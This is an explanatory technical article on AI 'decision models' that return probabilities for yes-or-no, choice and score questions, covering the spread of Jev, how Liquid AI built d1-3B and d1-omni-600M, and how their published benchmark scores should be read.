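Willison is most uncomfortable with a model that gives no reasons when its decisions affect people. He hopes nobody uses Jev to rank job applicants, because a single number could hide bias. In a small experiment, he asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cupertino, the wealthy home of Apple, ranked highest, and East Palo Alto, a poorer city with a mostly Latino population, ranked lowest.

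The experiment does not establish the cause, because "good" could refer to schools, safety, house prices or reputation, and Jev's answers do not show which of these affected the ranking. A more precise question, such as whether a city has a low burglary rate, would leave less room for hidden associations, and its answers would be easier to check against official figures.

Willison proposes experimenting to address the problem, since thousands of test requests to Jev cost only a few cents. An employer could take 1,000 applications and make two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's name. At 500 tokens per version, the test would use a million tokens and cost about 4 cents. If the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.003. An average gap of 0.01 between the two groups of names would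 therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

Such a test finds only the biases its designer thinks to look for. A model that treats different names equally might still give lower scores to applicants from certain schools or postcodes.

### Three weeks of copies and competitors

Jev spread quickly among software developers. Within 24 hours, 13% of the paying teams at Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells access to AI models, had used it. Constantin reports that no model had spread faster on Vercel's service. After five days, Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 projects exploring Jev on the code-sharing site GitHub. Vercel and OpenRouter, another reseller, each had to build a new type of interface because Jev's requests did not fit the format chat models use.

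Since TypeSafe AI had published neither Jev's weights nor its training method, other developers copied its behaviour, usually starting from existing open-weight models. Kev, which Jared Palmer published on GitHub, uses Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and comes in versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Maisa's djev starts from a version of Google's Gemma. By 20 September, Benchmark Heaven was comparing 21 systems, and SemIf came within a point of Jev in a ranking that weighted intelligence, calibration, speed and cost equally. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026) counted 173 open reproductions on a Hugging Face leaderboard on 19 October.

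The Decider and Winnow models were among the strongest open rivals when Liquid AI released its weights. 杨 lists Winnow-12B and two Deciders, one with 4 billion parameters and a larger one called Decider 35B-A3B. "A3B" in such a name usually means that the model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters to process each token. This reduces the calculation per token, but a computer still has to store all 35 billion. At four bits per parameter, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, too much for a phone, while Winnow-12B needs about 6 gigabytes and d1-3B about 1.6.

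Established companies also moved into decision models during the same three weeks. Ollama, which makes software for running open-weight models on personal computers, added support for them. Cloudflare introduced Clef, and OpenAI opened a Decisions API. Developers could now choose between several suppliers or run models themselves.

### Liquid AI's hosted d1

In late September, Liquid AI entered this market with a text-only trial of d1, hosted on the company's own servers. The trial was compatible with Jev's API, the interface through which a program sends requests, so developers who already used Jev could send the same questions to d1.

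The decision thresholds still needed checking after such a switch. Suppose a filter deletes messages with a spam probability above 0.85. If one model outputs 0.9 for each message in a group of which 90% are spam, and another outputs 0.8 for the same messages, the filter deletes them only with the first model. The program would run without an error, so only a test on messages with known answers would reveal the change.

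The full launch followed on 5 October. The hosted d1 now accepted images, which Jev did not, and Liquid AI promised to release open weights. Audio input reached the hosted service only in November, with Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026). That model cost $0.02 per million input tokens, less than half Jev's launch price. A more capable version, d1.2-ultra, cost $0.042, the same as Jev.

Liquid AI released the open-weight models d1-3B and d1-omni-600M on 7 October, as it had promised. The hosted d1 is a separate, stronger model whose weights remained private, so developers who had used it in the trial could not expect identical answers from the models they downloaded.

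## 7 October 2026: how d1-3B was built and how it answers

d1-3B answers Noul, Choice and Score questions about text, JSON records and images. The hosted d1 answers the same types of question but is a different model. According to 박정환, it scored about eleven points higher than d1-3B in Liquid AI's own tests on the Decision Index, a community benchmark for decision models.

| Property | d1-3B |
|---|---|
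| Parameters | 3.12 billion |
| Text backbone | 30 layers, same shape as LFM2.5-2.6B |
| Image encoder | SigLIP2 NaFlex, 400 million parameters |
| Maximum input | 32,768 tokens |
| Accepted input | Text, JSON, images |

The state, the questions and the permitted answers all have to fit within the input limit, which is roughly 24,000 words for English text alone.

Besides routing, moderation and visual inspection, Liquid AI's recommended uses include grading the output of other AI models and checking an agent's planned action before the agent carries it out.

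### Averaging two related networks

Liquid AI started from the vision-language model LFM2.5-VL-3B and averaged the weights of its text backbone with those of the text model LFM2.5-2.6B. The backbone and the text model have layers of the same shape, so each weight in one could be averaged with its counterpart in the other. Liquid AI presumably wanted to combine the text model's language skills with the vision model's ability to use image tokens.

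Both networks grew out of the same pre-trained backbone, as Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* confirms. Let w₀ stand for the weights of that backbone, and Δ_text and Δ_vision for the changes that later training made in each model. An equal average is then

½(w₀ + Δ_text) + ½(w₀ + Δ_vision) = w₀ + ½Δ_text + ½Δ_vision

The average keeps everything the two models have in common and half of each set of later changes. If both training runs changed a weight by the same amount in the same direction, the average keeps the full change, but equal changes in opposite directions cancel.

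Making half of a change to a network's weights does not necessarily bring half of the benefit. Whether averaging helps depends on the *loss*, the measure of the network's errors that training is meant to reduce. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 2)², so the best value of w is 2. Two versions with weights of 1.7 and 2.4 have losses of 0.09 and 0.16. Their average, 2.05, has a loss of only 0.0025 because the two weights are on opposite sides of 2. If the weights are instead 2.3 and 2.4, both are above 2, and their average has a loss of about 0.12, which is worse than the 0.09 at 2.3.

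Averaging two good networks can also produce a bad one. If the loss is (w² − 1)², the weights 1 and −1 are both perfect, but their average, 0, has a loss of 1. Large networks have many such separate solutions, partly because their units can swap places. In a tiny network, one unit might detect the word "refund" and another "password", with the billing score equal to the first unit's value minus the second's. A separately trained network might have the same two units in reverse order, with the signs in its output layer reversed to match. The two networks give identical scores. In their average, each unit responds half as strongly to both words, and each output weight is the average of 1 and −1, so the billing score is zero for every message.

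Networks that start from the same pre-trained weights usually avoid this problem, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) rarely changes the weights enough to swap the roles of units. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues coined the name *model soup* for an average of this kind. They fine-tuned many copies of one pre-trained image model with different settings, and found that averaging the weights often produced a more accurate model than the best single copy. Their *greedy soup* adds copies one at a time, starting with the best, and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out examples does not fall. This excludes copies whose weights have moved too far from the others.

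Liquid AI's two models started from the same base, so averaging their weights could plausibly produce a useful model. This was not guaranteed, because they had been trained separately for much longer than the copies in a typical model soup. LFM2.5-2.6B was trained in written reasoning and tool use, while LFM2.5-VL-3B was trained to answer questions about pictures directly. Averaging also changed the weights of the backbone to which the image encoder and projector had adapted. Liquid AI trained the averaged network further, which could correct such mismatches.

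### Merging several training runs

Liquid AI fine-tuned the averaged network several times, with different random seeds and data mixtures, and merged the resulting *checkpoints*, or saved sets of weights. The seed typically determines the order in which the network processes the training examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end with slightly different weights and make different mistakes on borderline cases.

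Merging reduces random error. Suppose each run leaves a weight at its best value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors of four runs are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4, or 0.1. If the loss is the squared distance from the best value, the expected loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Merging doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, such as those from wrong labels in the training data.

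A developer could instead run all four networks and average their probabilities, which is called an *ensemble*. That takes four times as much calculation and over 6 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. A merged network is the same size as a single one, which matters on a phone. Merging has a drawback for decision models, though. Wortsman and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration, while averaging weights did not have the same effect.

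### Long inputs, shuffled options and shortcuts

According to 박정환, Liquid AI found that training on long inputs, shuffling the order of the answer options and fixing shortcuts in the data made more difference than advanced techniques.

Training on long inputs helps with cases like a 10,000-token email thread in which a customer asks for a refund and withdraws the request halfway through. A model trained only on short messages could easily miss the withdrawal, because attention spreads over more tokens as the input grows. Suppose the decisive token has an attention score 5 higher than all the other tokens, whose scores are equal. Since exp(5) is about 148, the token gets 148/(148 + 99), or 60%, of the attention weight in a text of 100 tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it gets 148/(148 + 9,999), or 1.5%. To keep 60%, the score difference would have to grow from 5 to about 9.6. The two base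 models could already process long texts, but fine-tuning only on short examples could have weakened that ability.

Liquid AI shuffled the options so that the model would judge their content and not learn to favour a position, such as the first in the list. If the first option is correct in most training examples, the model can lower its loss by adding a bonus to whatever comes first. Suppose a message gives billing a score of 1.0 and technical support 0.5, and the bonus is 1.0. With billing listed first, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, which gives billing a probability of 0.82. With technical support first, they are 1.0 and 1.5, and billing's probability falls to 0.38. The program would send the same message to a different team because a developer had reordered the list. After shuffling, the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position, so the bonus no longer lowers the loss.

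A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, a factory might photograph all its damaged parts on a dark repair bench and all its good parts on a bright assembly line. A network could get every training picture right using only the background. On the assembly line, it would classify every part as good, including the damaged ones. Photographing both kinds of part in both places removes the shortcut.

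Text has shortcuts too. If someone writes false statements for Noul questions by inserting "not" into true ones, a network can learn to give a low probability to any statement containing "not", whatever the message says. Training a model on the questions without the states can reveal such a flaw. If the model still does better than chance, the questions give away some of the answers. Pairing each statement with one message that makes it true and another that makes it false can fix this.

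Ordinary testing can miss all of these errors. If the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples, they have the same short texts, order of options and dark bench, so a flawed model scores well.

### A camera frame and three questions

Suppose a camera above a conveyor belt photographs a parcel, and a program adds a JSON record with the parcel's number and destination. The picture and the record together form the state. In Liquid AI's request format for its hosted models, the state appears once, and each question has a name, a type and instructions. This invented request has one question of each type.

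| Name | Type | Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| label | Noul | The address label is fully visible. | yes, no |
| condition | Choice | What condition is the parcel in? | intact, dented, torn |
| belt | Score | How full is the belt? | 0 empty, 1 a few parcels, 2 full, 3 jammed |

The image encoder and projector first turn the picture into tokens, 256 for a frame of 512 × 512 pixels. If the JSON record takes another 24 tokens and the questions with their answers take 120, the sequence is 400 tokens long, with the state first and the questions after it.

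The network processes this sequence in one forward pass. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) explains that although each token in a decoder can draw only on earlier tokens, the computer can calculate all 400 positions of a layer together because it has the whole input from the start. Only the 30 layers have to run one after another. Engineers call this pass *prefill*, and a decision model stops after it.

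Because the state comes before the questions, the image tokens have the same internal representations whether a question is about the label or the belt. The tokens of each question then draw on the relevant parts of the picture through attention.

This order allows many questions to be answered after processing the state once. Hume points out that asking Q questions in separate requests means processing the state Q times, while a shared request processes it only once. The three parcel questions would take 960 tokens (3 × 280 + 120) in separate requests, compared with 400 in a shared one. With a 4,000-token report and 50 questions of 40 tokens each, separate requests would take 202,000 tokens and a shared one 6,000.

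A rough comparison in *Strands Decider* (Brooker, 2026) gives no sign that a decoder is much less accurate than a bidirectional encoder. Brooker compared a 2-billion-parameter decision model, which he and his colleagues had built from a Qwen3.5 decoder, with a 2.6-billion-parameter encoder. On a test called JevBench, the encoder was slightly more accurate, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the decoder's training runs, and the encoder's calibration was slightly worse. On another test, the two had equal calibration and the encoder performed slightly worse. The encoder was clearly faster. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed in size and pre-training.

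### Reading the answers

After the last layer, the network has a list of numbers for every position in the sequence. The *language-model head*, the output layer that d1-3B inherits from its text backbone, can turn each list into a raw score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For each question, the software reads the scores at a set position and uses only those for the permitted answers. The parcel request needs nine scores: two for the label, three for the condition and four for the belt.

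An answer such as "a few parcels" has several tokens, but the head gives one score per token. The simplest solution is to give each answer a short label, such as a letter or digit, and read that label's score. Brooker's model instead has a *pointer head*, an output layer that usually scores positions in the input rather than entries in the vocabulary.

The software applies softmax to each question separately. With invented scores, the parcel request gives these results.

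| Question | Answer | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| label | yes | 1.5 | 0.881 |
| | no | −0.5 | 0.119 |
| condition | intact | 0.4 | 0.288 |
| | dented | 1.2 | 0.641 |
| | torn | −1.0 | 0.071 |
| belt | 0 empty | −1.0 | 0.049 |
| | 1 a few parcels | 0.5 | 0.220 |
| | 2 full | 1.5 | 0.598 |
| | 3 jammed | 0.0 | 0.133 |

For the Noul question, the result is 0.88, the probability that the label is fully visible. The model is most uncertain at 0.5, not at low values. A result of 0.03 would mean a 97% probability that part of the label is hidden.

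A Choice answer includes a *confidence* value. In Liquid AI's diagram of d1-3B, the example answer has a confidence of 0.62, which is also the probability of its most likely option. By that rule, the answer "dented" for the parcel's condition has a confidence of 0.64.

Confidence alone can be a poor basis for a decision because it leaves out the other options. Suppose a worker's inspection costs 1 euro, and an uninspected torn parcel loses goods worth 19 euros on average. Inspection is then worthwhile when the probability of "torn" is above 1/19, or about 0.053. Here it is 0.071, so the program should send the parcel for inspection even though "dented" is nine times as probable.

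For the Score question, the weighted average is 0.220 + 2 × 0.598 + 3 × 0.133, or about 1.8, just below "full". A very different set of probabilities can give the same average. If glare hides most of the belt, the model might give 0.4 to "empty" and 0.6 to "jammed", which also averages 1.8. A program that stops the belt when it jams should therefore use the probability of "jammed" (level 3), which is 0.13 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

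### Whether one question can affect another

In a decoder, a question may be able to affect the questions after it, but not those before it. Liquid AI's diagram, as 박정환 describes it, shows the state and three questions passing through the network as one sequence. Unless something keeps the questions separate, the tokens of the third can draw on the first two. If an earlier question contains the statement "The parcel is torn", the word "torn" could raise the score of "torn" in a later question about the parcel's condition.

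The software reads all the answers after the pass has finished, so it does not insert the answer to one question into the next. But the internal numbers from which it reads the first answer already exist in the lower layers, and later tokens could draw on those too.

Other decision models answer each question independently of the others. Hume sent about 10,000 requests to Jev, some with the questions reordered, and concluded that it answers each question using the shared state but not the other questions. Jev is a closed model, and Hume inferred this without access to its internals. Brooker built the same separation into his test encoder by restricting attention so that each question could attend only to the state and itself.

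Restricting attention would not fully separate the questions in d1-3B, because most of its layers are short convolutions. At the start of a question, each convolution mixes in the last two tokens of the previous question. Across all the convolution layers, information could travel up to 44 tokens into the next question, which is longer than many questions. To separate the questions fully, the software would have to restart the convolutions from the end of the state for each one. It is unconfirmed whether d1-3B does this.

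Because developers have the weights, they can test whether earlier questions affect later answers. They can take a few hundred of their own pictures or messages, ask the same question alone, before the other questions and after them, and compare the probabilities. Differences in the third decimal place may come from rounding. Larger shifts that appear only when the question comes after the others would show that the earlier questions affect the answer. In that case, the most important question should go first or in its own request, and new questions should go at the end, where they can't change existing answers.

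## 7 October 2026: how d1-omni-600M takes in images and speech

d1-omni-600M answers Noul, Choice and Score questions with less than a fifth of d1-3B's parameters, and it also accepts speech. Liquid AI built it by attaching a vision encoder and an audio encoder to LFM2.5-Encoder-350M, its bidirectional text encoder. 박정환 gives these specifications.

| Property | d1-omni-600M |
|---|---|
| Shared body and decision head | 381 million parameters |
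| Vision encoder | 94 million parameters, SigLIP2 |
| Audio encoder | 112 million parameters, 17-layer FastConformer |
| Total | 587 million parameters |
| Accepted input | Text, with either an image or a speech recording |
| Maximum input | 16,384 tokens, but only 896 of text beside an image |
| Recordings | Up to 30 seconds, 16 kHz, mono |

Every request uses the shared body. A request with a picture also uses the vision encoder, for a total of 475 million parameters, and a request with a recording also uses the audio encoder, for a total of 493 million.

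### The decision head

The language-model head in d1-3B turns a list of 2,048 numbers into a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so it has 128,000 × 2,048, or about 262 million, weights. A *decision head* is an output layer, or a small group of layers, that scores only the permitted answers, so it can be much smaller. Judging by its name, LFM2.5-Encoder-350M has about 350 million parameters, which leaves roughly 30 million of the 381 million for the head and any other additions to the body.

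The simplest heads have a fixed set of outputs. Liquid AI's *Use Cases* includes a security model with ten heads on top of LFM2.5-350M. In one pass of about 10 milliseconds on an H100, the model returns an attack verdict, a risk score, the attacker's likely next tactic and other results. A company would have to train another head to add a new kind of result.

Developers write new questions and answers for each request to d1-omni-600M, so its head has to work with answers that never appeared in training. One way to do this is to use the same learned weights for every option, multiplying each number in the body's list for that option by its weight and adding the results. Suppose someone says "Turn the heating down in the bedroom", and the options are heating, lights, music and none of these. If the list for "heating" is 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 (real lists are far longer) and the weights are 1.5,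 0.4 and 1.0, the score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 2.2. The same weights might give "lights" a score of 0.3. The weights can work for any option because the body has already combined the option's text with the recording and the question.

A disadvantage of a new decision head is that it usually starts with random weights and has to learn its task from labelled decisions, whereas a language-model head has already learned during pre-training which words fit a context.

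### What a bidirectional encoder gains and gives up

d1-3B reads the state before the questions, so it has to represent the state in a way that works for any question. In a bidirectional encoder, the representation of the state can depend on the question. For example, when the network processes the message "You charged me after I cancelled, and now the app won't open", it can emphasise "charged" if the question is about payments, or "won't open" if it is about technical faults. This could help a small network, which has less room to represent every detail. However, the accuracy advantage may be slight, since Brooker's encoder and decoder performed about equally well.

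The encoder cannot reuse its work on earlier turns of a conversation. Because it is bidirectional, a new token can change the representation of every earlier one, so the network has to process the whole input again. The *GLiClass Model Router*, a program that classifies each turn of a conversation, stores its results for earlier turns and processes only the new tokens. For a conversation of 20 turns with 100 tokens each and a decision after every turn, a decoder processes 2,000 tokens in total, while an encoder processes 100 + 200 + … + 2,000 = 21,000. The encoder does not have this disadvantage for a single message with all its questions known in advance.

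Unlike in d1-3B, questions in a shared request may also affect each other in both directions. Adding a question at the end could change all the existing answers unless the software keeps the questions separate.

### A smaller vision encoder

The vision encoder comes from LFM2.5-VL-450M, a small vision-language model. The rest of that model has about 350 million parameters, the same size as the decoder that Liquid AI converted into LFM2.5-Encoder-350M. So the vision encoder had probably already been trained with a close relative of d1-omni-600M's body.

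In the body, image tokens and question tokens can use information from each other. If the question is whether a parcel's address label is torn, the word "torn" can affect how the body processes the tokens for that part of the picture. But the vision encoder finishes before the question comes in, so if its output leaves out a hairline tear, the body cannot recover it. d1-omni-600M's vision encoder is more likely to lose such details than d1-3B's because it has less than a quarter of the parameters.

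### From sound to probabilities

A 16 kHz recording contains 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. It can represent frequencies up to half that rate, 8,000 hertz, which is enough for intelligible speech. *Mono* means one channel. If a phone system records the customer and the employee on separate channels, the developer has to choose one or mix them.

Software then converts the measurements into a *spectrogram*, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Omi Med STT v1*, a medical transcription model that also has a FastConformer, starts with the same conversion. A common setting produces one column every 10 milliseconds, with 80 frequency bands. At this setting, a four-second request of 64,000 measurements becomes 400 columns of 80 numbers each. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, where human hearing distinguishes pitch more finely.

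FastConformer processes this grid. NVIDIA introduced it in 2023 as a faster version of Conformer, a speech network that Google published in 2020. FastConformer begins with *downsampling*, which shortens the sequence by merging neighbouring columns. In NVIDIA's *Parakeet-unified-en-0.6b*, which also uses FastConformer, downsampling reduces the length to an eighth. Three convolutions can do this if each moves two steps at a time, so that 400 columns become 200, then 100, then 50. Each of the 50 columns represents a step of 80 milliseconds.

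Downsampling saves the most work on long recordings. Thirty seconds of sound produce 3,000 columns, and comparing each column with itself and every other would take 9 million comparisons in each attention layer. Downsampling leaves 375 lists, which need about 141,000 comparisons, 64 times fewer.

The lists then pass through 17 layers, each containing convolution and attention. The convolution mixes each list with its neighbours on both sides. At a typical width of nine positions, it covers 0.72 seconds, enough for the sounds within a word. Attention connects any two moments in the recording, so if a noise covers the middle of "heating", the network can use "bedroom" and "down" to work out the missing sound.

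Liquid AI's earlier speech model, *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B*, also feeds the output of a FastConformer-based encoder into a language model. Liquid AI says that encoder has 115 million parameters, so the one in d1-omni-600M is probably closely related.

The body processes the 50 audio lists and the tokens of the question and its options in one forward pass. The decision head then scores the options. If heating scores 2.2, lights 0.3, music −0.8 and "none of these" −0.5, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.79, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05.

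### Deciding without a transcript

The usual alternative is to transcribe the recording with one model and classify the text with another. Skipping the transcript removes a source of errors. Liquid AI's *LFM2-Audio* compares four transcription systems by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rates were 1.8% to 2.7% on clear audiobook recordings, but 14.4% to 16.7% on recordings of meetings.

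If errors were independent, a ten-word request would have an 82% chance of being transcribed perfectly at a word error rate of 2%, and a 20% chance at 15%. Many errors are harmless, such as "a bedroom" for "the bedroom", but writing "on" for "off" reverses the request.

A transcript can also omit uncertainty about what was said. Suppose the word in a noisy recording could be "off" or "on", and it is "off" in 60% of such recordings. The transcriber writes "off", and the text model, which receives only the transcript, gives a probability of 0.98 that the speaker wants the heating off. Its expected Brier score is (0.98 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.38. A well-calibrated model that processes the sound directly would give 0.6 and score 0.24. A transcription system can supply confidence values, but the developer has to include them in the decision.

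The recording also contains the speaker's tone, which a transcript usually omits. For example, "Great, that's just what I needed" can be sincere or sarcastic. d1-omni-600M can use tone only if its training examples linked tone to the right answers, and simple requests to an assistant do little to teach that link.

Without a transcript, mistakes are harder to diagnose. If the program turns off the lights instead of the heating, a developer with a transcript can see whether the transcriber got the word wrong or the classifier misclassified the command. Staff can also search a transcript or check it when a customer complains.

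Some tasks need the speaker's exact words. For "Wake me at 7:35", d1-omni-600M can send the request to the alarm program, but it cannot write the time. The developer could ask a Choice question with all 1,440 minutes of the day as options, but a transcript is much more practical. A transcript also lets the developer use d1-3B, which is larger and accepts longer inputs.

### Limits on each request

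A request can include an image or a recording, but not both. If a visitor holds a parcel up to a doorbell camera and asks aloud, "Is this yours?", the model can't combine the question with the address on the parcel. The developer could use another model to transcribe the question and submit the text with the image.

Recordings can be at most 30 seconds long, so a five-minute phone call has to be cut into at least ten clips. A cut could split a sentence like "I don't want a refund" after "don't". Starting a new 30-second clip every 20 seconds keeps any phrase of up to ten seconds whole in at least one clip, but it requires 15 clips, which creates more opportunities for false alarms. If the model wrongly detects a refund request in 2% of clips, and the errors are independent, 26% of five-minute calls will have at least one false alarm. No single clip will include both a refund request at the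 start of the call and its withdrawal four minutes later.

The 16,384-token limit allows about 12,000 words of English. It is half of d1-3B's limit but twice the limit of about 8,000 tokens that Liquid AI lists for its LFM2.5 encoders. With an image, the limit for text drops to 896 tokens, or about 650 words. That is plenty for a parcel's JSON record and three questions, but too little for a full insurance policy alongside a photograph of a damaged car. If each question and its answers take 40 tokens, 50 questions about one picture need three requests, and the model must process the picture each time.

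According to 杨, the speech training covered only English speakers making requests to an assistant, so it included requests like "Turn the heating down" but not a customer's complaint in German, a meeting with several speakers or the sound of breaking glass. An option like "none of these" offers only limited protection for such unfamiliar recordings, because the model has to recognise from the sound that the option applies.

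### An early research release

Liquid AI calls d1-omni-600M an early research release, while d1-3B is a regular release. The label marks d1-omni-600M as an experiment that developers should test before building a product on it. Both models have the same licence, so the label adds no limits on who may use d1-omni-600M. Liquid AI published no response times for the model.

Adapting it to other kinds of speech is also difficult. In its November documentation, Liquid AI lists d1-omni-600M as not trainable, meaning that the company documents no way to fine-tune it, though it does for the successor, d1-omni-2B. Developers can download d1-omni-600M's weights and write their own training program, but they would have to work out how to train the audio encoder, the body and the decision head together. For text-only tasks, they can fine-tune LFM2.5-Encoder-350M with standard software.

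A company considering the model for voice requests could first test it on its own recordings, including the accents, microphones and background noise it expects. If the model is 90% accurate on 300 recordings, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is small enough to detect a serious weakness. But if only 30 of the recordings have heavy background noise, the margin for those alone is about 11 points.

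## The accuracy results published with the two models

Liquid AI's main accuracy figure for d1-3B is 48.57 points on Decision Index 0.2.1, a community benchmark that covers many kinds of decision. The company also published averages for seven public text datasets and 11 image benchmarks. d1-omni-600M came within five points of d1-3B on the text datasets but scored only 15.95 on the Index.

### The Decision Index and JevBench

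In the weeks after Jev's release, each project that copied it reported results on tests of its own choosing, so developers had no fair way to compare them. apolinário, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, built the unofficial Decision Index as a common test. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (박정환, 2026), a survey dated 5 October, reports that the Index then covered 70 models, all tested on the same 38 benchmarks with the same type of GPU. The scoring program is open source, so developers can run it themselves.

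The Index has separate results for categories such as Tools, Arts and Knowledge. Its questions are in English, and only two of the 70 models have Korean among their listed languages. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can sort complaints in Korean or German.

JevBench, run by the website Benchmark Heaven, also measures speed and price. Its version 1.2 contains 534 decisions, 220 of them hard, and sends them one at a time from a server in Germany. Each model gets a mark out of 100 for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For Jev, in September, this was

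(90 × 83 × 83 × 52)^(1/4) ≈ 75.4

A single low mark pulls a geometric mean down sharply. According to Benchmark Heaven, the chat model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Jev on intelligence (96) and calibration (97) but got only 17 for cost. Its overall score was 57.8, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary average of its four marks.

The two benchmarks can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. In early October, an 8-bit version of Winnow-12B scored 73.2 on JevBench against Jev's 72.1, while Jev was almost eight points ahead of Winnow-12B on the Decision Index. For developers planning to run d1-3B on a phone or a factory computer, the Index is the better guide to accuracy, because JevBench's marks for speed and cost depend on the hardware and prices in its own tests.

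### Scores on Decision Index 0.2.1

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted d1 | closed model | about 60 |
| Jev | closed model | 57.91 |
| Surogate Rune 26B-A4B v3 | 26 billion | 57.44 |
| Decider chat | 31 billion | 57.33 |
| Winnow-12B | 12 billion | 50.02 |
| d1-3B | 3.12 billion | 48.57 |
| Decider 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 47.11 |
| d1-omni-600M | 587 million | 15.95 |

Liquid AI measured the scores of all three d1 models itself. The hosted d1's figure comes from a chart, and the company had reported 58.9 for that model in September, as 박정환 notes in the account of the release. By Liquid AI's measurements, the hosted d1 scored slightly higher than Jev.

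杨 writes that d1-3B beat every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters and that only Winnow-12B scored higher. The second claim can hold only for the models in Liquid AI's own comparison, because two others were already more than eight points ahead of d1-3B on the leaderboard, Surogate Rune (by about nine points) and Decider chat. Both need far more memory, though. At four bits per parameter, Surogate Rune takes up 13 gigabytes and Decider chat 15.5, compared with about 1.6 for d1-3B.

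Decider chat is Google's general-purpose model Gemma 4 31B with no extra training. Its developers only changed the software to get an answer by reading the scores of the permitted options. It came within 0.6 points of Jev on the Index, so a large enough language model can do well there without special training for decisions. A model as small as d1-3B has less general ability and may gain more from such training, but finding out would require its base model's Index score.

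The scores are probably not plain percentages of correct answers. Random guessing gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right and 25% of questions with four options. On a test made up of such questions, an accuracy of 15.95% would be worse than guessing. Benchmark designers often rescale accuracy so that guessing earns zero and a perfect result earns 100:

score = 100 × (a − g) / (1 − g)

Here a is the model's accuracy and g is the accuracy of random guessing. If the Index uses this rule, its scores correspond to these accuracies.

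| Model | Index score | Accuracy if all questions were yes-or-no | Accuracy if all had four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 57.91 | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| d1-3B | 48.57 | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| d1-omni-600M | 15.95 | 58.0% | 37.0% |

On this reading, d1-omni-600M does only slightly better than chance. Alternatively, many questions may have long lists of options. A program that guesses among 50 tools is right only 2% of the time, so a plain accuracy of 15.95% would then be well above chance.

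### Strong on tools, weak on knowledge

d1-3B scored 74.5 in the Tools category, 36.3 in Arts and 23.8 in Knowledge. Taken alone, these numbers suggest that it is good at one thing and bad at two. But 杨 reports that d1-3B led the comparison in both Tools and Arts, so its 36.3 in Arts was a good result on tests that all the models found hard. Knowledge is a real weakness, because there d1-3B fell behind its rivals.

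This pattern makes sense for a small model. In a typical tool decision, a user writes "Move my dentist appointment to Friday", and the model has to choose between functions that create, change and delete calendar entries. The message and the function descriptions contain everything it needs. But to answer which of four countries signed a treaty, the model has to rely on facts stored in its parameters during training. A network with 3 billion parameters has less room for such facts than one with 12 or 30 billion. LFM2.5-2.6B, one of the two models that Liquid AI averaged to make d1-3B, had the same weakness. A decision model also can't write out intermediate steps to help it recall a fact, as a chat model can.

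Developers can often avoid the problem by adding the facts to the state. Suppose an online pharmacy wants to know whether a customer's message asks for a prescription-only medicine. On its own, d1-3B would need to have learned the legal status of each product. If the state lists the shop's prescription-only medicines, the model only has to match a name in the message, perhaps misspelt, with one on the list. At six tokens per name, 2,000 names take 12,000 tokens, which fits within d1-3B's 32,768-token limit but makes each request slower.

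### A score without a leaderboard entry

Liquid AI obtained the score of 48.57 by running the official scoring program itself and did not submit d1-3B to the leaderboard. The questions and scoring rules were the same as for other models, but the company controlled everything else, including how it phrased the questions for its model and which checkpoint it tested.

Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score can in itself raise the published score. Suppose a company has ten equally good checkpoints whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the company tests all ten on the benchmark and publishes the best result, that result will be about 0.8 points too high on average, which is more than half of d1-3B's 1.46-point lead over Decider 35B-A3B. A company can avoid this error by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

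Anyone with a suitable GPU can check Liquid AI's figure for d1-3B, since the weights and the scoring program are public. Outsiders can also send the questions to the hosted d1 through its API, but Liquid AI can change the model behind it, so a later test may not measure the same model.

### Seven text datasets

On seven public text datasets, d1-3B averaged 82.9, Decider 4B 81.1 and d1-omni-600M 78.4. d1-omni-600M trailed d1-3B by 4.5 points, compared with 32.6 points on the Index, and had the highest score on two of the datasets, Civil Comments (95.8) and PAWS-X (79.5).

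Civil Comments is a collection of readers' comments from news sites. The model must decide whether each comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Human raters judged only about 8% of the full collection toxic. If the test has the same proportion and the score is plain accuracy, a program that always answers "not toxic" would score about 92. d1-omni-600M's score of 95.8 would then mean 42 errors per 1,000 comments, compared with 80 for that program. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than a reader might assume from the score alone. A developer who wants to filter comments needs to know how many of the toxic ones the model finds, which overall accuracy does not measure.

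PAWS-X tests whether a model can tell if two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing, in English and six other languages. "The museum lent the bank a painting" and "The bank lent the museum a painting" contain the same words but reverse the lender and the borrower, so a program that only counts shared words fails. A bidirectional encoder may have an advantage on such pairs because its representation of each sentence can draw on the other.

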